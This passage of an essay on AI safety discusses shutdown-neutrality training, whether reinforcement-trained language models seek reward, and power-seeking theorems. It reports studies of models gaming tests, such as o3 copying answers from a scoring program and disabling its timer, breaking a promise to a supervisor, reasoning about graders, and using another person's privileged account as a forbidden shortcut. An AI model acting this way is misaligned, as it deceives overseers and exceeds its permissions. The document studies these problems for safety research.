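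Their defence is that a deployed agent would seldom choose its length of life directly. It would act as if the time of shutdown were beyond its control, which is enough for most work. A coding agent can fix a calendar program without trying to influence when its user will stop it. The agent should lose usefulness mainly in jobs where staying in operation is part of the work. The drone from the first section flies away from a crowd of phone users to recharge its battery, accepting a loss now so that it can fly for longer. If training had taught it to treat a flat battery as a kind of shutdown, it might stay with the crowd until its battery ran out and it crashed.

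The later experiments contain a hint of this problem. In some control prompts, influencing shutdown also gave a better score for every length of life, so a neutral agent should have chosen to influence it. Qwen mostly did, but Llama had become less likely to influence shutdown at all, even when this made its results worse. This mistake is fairly tolerable in a safety measure, but it supports Thorstad's claim that the remedy has a downside.

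Whether DReST is worth its drawbacks depends on how well less demanding methods work. Developers could insert genuine and fake shutdown requests into ordinary agentic training, and reward a model for obeying the genuine ones and ignoring the fake ones. Thorstad thinks that more experience of shutdown requests in training is sensible. This training should reduce the failures that Biyani and colleagues measured. It would do less about an agent that tries to stop anyone from sending the request, because developers would have to anticipate each way of doing so, as Thornley warned. DReST is meant for that case, since a neutral agent would have no reason to look for a way to block the request.

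## Whether trained language models pursue their reward

Thornley's theorems assume that training leaves an agent with stable preferences of some kind. Many researchers in the 2010s expected, more specifically, that an agent trained on a reward would want that reward. The last of the six conditions, that the trained system pursues its reward, expresses this expectation. The condition can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

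Suppose a model stops a calendar program from crashing by deleting 29 February, and the program still passes its tests. The model may have learned to do this in training, where similar patches passed. In that case it is exploiting a faulty score, which it can do without thinking about scores. Or it may have worked out which tests would probably run and written whatever would pass them. In that case it is reasoning about the grader, the program or model that assigns the score. A model could also value reward for its own sake. It would then care about the calendar only as a means to reward, and would alter the record of its score rather than repair the program if it could do either.

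### What a reward does to a network

In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of an RL agent. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only scales how strongly training reinforces the actions the model has just taken. The update rule does not itself give the model a desire for reward or any information that a reward exists.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish and bins, which strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn what the button does and could press it itself, but its training has never reinforced any interest in buttons. Pressing it would also gradually turn the robot into a machine that presses buttons and neglects the rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much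 as people avoid addictive drugs they know they would enjoy.

Turner defined a reward optimiser strictly, as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He accepted that such agents were possible but saw no reason to expect them by default.

Pretraining complicates the argument because a language model, unlike the robot, starts out with relevant concepts: it has read about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning. Some of its attempts to fix the calendar will therefore include thoughts about the tests from the start of training. Suppose the model reasons about the tests in half of its attempts and only about leap years in the other half, and that the first kind succeeds six times in ten and the second five times in ten. GRPO then gives the first kind an average advantage of about +0.1 and the second about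 −0.1, so over many updates thoughts about the tests become more common. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the original argument, and that the question was empirical.

### Search and selection

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Gwern's clearest case is AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations of a game before it moves. The network that evaluates positions may overrate captured pieces, but a deeper search corrects the error because it gets closer to the actual result. Go programs of this type gave up territory when they were ahead to make victory more certain, since their reward depended on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that such a program might still be pursuing victory, or something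 else that had accompanied reward in the past, instead of the reward signal. The distinction is fair, but a program that searches well enough will choose whatever the score favours over the things that usually accompany a high score.

Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. GRPO is one of these. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even for these methods, because of meta-learning. A network trained on many different tasks can learn a general procedure for finding out what succeeds in a new one. A coding agent does something like this when it runs the visible tests, sees two failures and revises its patch. It is searching for a solution through the text it writes during the rollout, even though the training algorithm contains no search.

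Another reply is that motives may not matter. Training keeps whatever scores well, so a successful model will behave in training much like a reward-seeker, whatever its motives. Turner answered that selecting for reward equally selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that approach red objects as strongly as it favours agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many choose to have none.

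Whether a model pursues its reward or something that accompanies it makes no difference as long as the two occur together, but after release they often don't. A model pursuing something other than its reward is not reassuring in itself, since an agent that has learned to pursue red objects is no closer to doing what its designers intended.

### What the power-seeking theorems assumed

Turner's argument undermined some of his best-known work. In 2021, he and his colleagues had proved that for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the three states the agent can reach by staying on, so an optimal agent stays on in three cases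 out of four.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted about these papers, which had treated reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so it would stop misleading people about what RL training produces. The theorem is correct, but it describes the optimal policy for a reward function, and a trained network is rarely optimal for anything.

Krakovna and Kramar tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assumed only that the agent learns some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal, which need not be the training reward. Their example is the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned either "get the coin" or "get to the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the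 end.

The proof also assumes that, in the new situation, the agent can never return to a state from training but can return repeatedly to some of the new states. These assumptions fit language models poorly. If a state is the whole text so far, nearly every state is new, but none recurs because the text keeps growing. If a state is the condition of a computer, states recur, but many will have occurred in training.

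Thorstad (2024) objects more broadly, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that an agent may not do whatever it takes to get something that would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also warns against confusing what training rewards with what a network learns to compute, which is close to Turner's point. The theorems describe what would follow if a model had a certain kind of goal, so only experiments can show whether language models have one.

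### Exploiting faulty scores

Plenty of evidence shows that language models exploit faulty scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the step that measured the real running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

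An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated at some point in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to think of doing so.

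None of METR's instructions came close to stopping o3 from planning exploits on one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results, with 20 attempts for each version of the prompt. With the original prompt, o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was 95 percent when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended, 80 percent when it asked o3 not to cheat, and 70 percent both when it asked o3 not to "reward hack" and when it explained that the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few attempts, the differences may well be due to chance.

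METR points out that o3 received no reward in any of these tests. Training had probably reinforced the behaviour it showed, and a habit would explain that behaviour as well as a desire for reward would.

Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects later cases. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of one benchmark in about 80 percent of its attempts. In June, Cursor had another model review Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions to a set of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of them as the result of finding a known answer. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but the exploits have become more elaborate.

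In November 2025, Anthropic studied the wider consequences of models learning to exploit scores in training. According to Rogero's summary, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Tuning with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success when it told the model in the training prompt that exploits were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The broader misbehaviour became less common. An exploit earns the same reward with or without permission, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned. This fits Turner's account, in which a reward strengthens whatever produced the action. That may include a willingness to break rules when the model has no permission to exploit, but may be closer to following instructions when it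 does. Researchers do not understand well why the technique works, and later experiments have found gaps in it.

### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for "metagaming," which they define as reasoning about scores or oversight that lie outside the story of the task.

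At the start of the run, the model remarked in 2 percent of its attempts at alignment tests that it might be in one. By the end, it did so in 20.6 percent, although the run included no training on such tests. It never made such remarks on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. Metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

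The model's remarks about evaluation became much more common as training went on in a version of a question-and-answer test where a high score would prevent its deployment. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent deployment instead.

OpenAI then compared the end of this run with the released model, which had also been through safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
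|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| High score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The model may have improved on the log test because it had learned to be honest, or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns.

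Thinking about the grader did not necessarily change what the model did. In one test, it reasoned more and more about oversight, yet its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. The rate of successful score exploitation also stayed very low throughout the run, and the model showed no misalignment on a subset of the tests from Anthropic's study. So a model can reason about its grader without the exploits that METR found or the misbehaviour that Anthropic found. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, expresses doubt that the published transcripts show metagaming. OpenAI accepts that a reader cannot tell from the written reasoning why the model took a misaligned action.

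### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI leaders who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, its beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference.

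The opposing preferences were essential because, if the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model whose goal was to help users might have adopted the grader's style on the assumption that users would like it too. The documents also never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate.

Højmark's team first tried the method on three models, each trained to please one target: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests it found a slight preference for the grader in the model trained to please users. The team then applied it to four checkpoints from the same o3 run. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

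In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it already tended to break its promise in order to finish the task. A fixed habit would explain that rate but not the fall to 9 percent, because it would not depend on what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

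Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

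In 2024, Turner wrote that nobody had ever used RL to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. The late o3 checkpoint makes this claim much harder to defend, because it sometimes wrote down both what the grader would reward and what OpenAI's leaders wanted, then chose the former. But these results come mainly from one training run without safety training and from fairly short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so finding nothing in another model would not prove much.

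### Reward for its own sake

None of this shows that a model values reward for its own sake. A model might seek a grader's approval as an end, to avoid modification, or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover all of these motives because the model's behavior looks the same under each when a grader is present. In one transcript they chose as a striking example, an o3 checkpoint names graders as its ultimate priority, above users. But a sentence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence about what the model would do in other circumstances.

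Turner's strict definition suggests a better experiment. Researchers could convince a model that the result would affect neither its training nor its future use, then let it choose between finishing a task and getting a higher recorded score. A model that sought approval only to protect something else would have no reason to choose the score. None of these studies attempted the experiment, which would be hard to carry out because capable models often suspect they are being tested.

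Researchers can also test less directly, by looking for side effects of a long-term goal, such as attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown. In 2025, He and colleagues asked whether models trained by RL pursue such instrumental goals more than models tuned with human feedback. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined the same question by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks on behaviors such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

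| Stage of training | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After tuning on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RL on checkable tasks, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL on checkable tasks, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell well below its starting point. Much of the rise came before RL began, during the tuning on preferred answers. The further rise to the peak amounts to six tasks, which could easily be noise, and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers at that point. The later fall is more convincing, but the experiment cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, so if the later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, some answers may have ended before the relevant part. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a situation rather than what it does.

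*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models acted in seven realistic office and engineering tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. For example, a model that needed a computing job to run before a deadline could submit it under someone else's privileged account. Programs then checked the state of the computer to determine which route the model had taken.

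The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking shortcuts in about 17 percent of their runs, while the other eight models averaged about 2 percent. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Emphasising that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This looks more like an effort to finish the assigned task than a general drive to acquire resources, since a general drive should also have appeared when the official route was open. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know whether a learned desire for reward was involved. Their tasks were short and the stakes low, so the results cannot rule out longer-term goals that the models would act on only when there was more to gain.

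### What the early proposals need

Condition 6 therefore partly holds. Scores shape models' behavior, including their faults, and at least some models trained heavily by RL also act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. Nobody has shown that a language model values reward for its own sake. The early proposals differ in how much of the condition they need.

| Proposal | Behaviour follows the score, faults included | System acts on beliefs about its overseers | System has a stable goal |
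|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Inferred rewards, used as training scores | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Safe interruptibility | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| DReST | Needed | Assumed by the problem | Assumed by the problem |
| Utility indifference | Not needed | Assumed by the problem | Needed |
| Assistance games | Needed, if RL trains the assistant | Needed | Needed: the person's reward |

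An impact penalty makes sense if a model would otherwise exploit what the score leaves out, and if subtracting points changes its behaviour. The model doesn't have to pursue the points for this to work. But the penalty could be less effective if the model reasons about the grader. A model that loses points for deleting log files may learn to preserve log files, or it may learn that graders inspect them. Either lesson would lead it to preserve logs in the sandbox, but only the first would reliably protect a customer's logs. Rewards that developers infer from demonstrations carry the same risk.

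Safe interruptibility is less vulnerable to this problem because its proofs are about the learning rule. They hold whatever the agent wants, even if it has no concept of interruption.

The o3 results show a model adjusting its behaviour to what it believes about those who judge it, which is part of what the work on indifference to shutdown assumes. That work also assumes that the agent has a goal it would protect from shutdown, and there is much less evidence for this. DReST might still be useful without such a goal, because it trains a pattern of choices directly, whereas utility indifference needs a utility function to correct.

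Assistance games require the most of the trained system, because it has to pursue what the person wants. A model that cared only about its reward would not meet this requirement. It would ask a question when asking raised its reward, and it would have a reason to steer the person towards wishes that were easy to satisfy.
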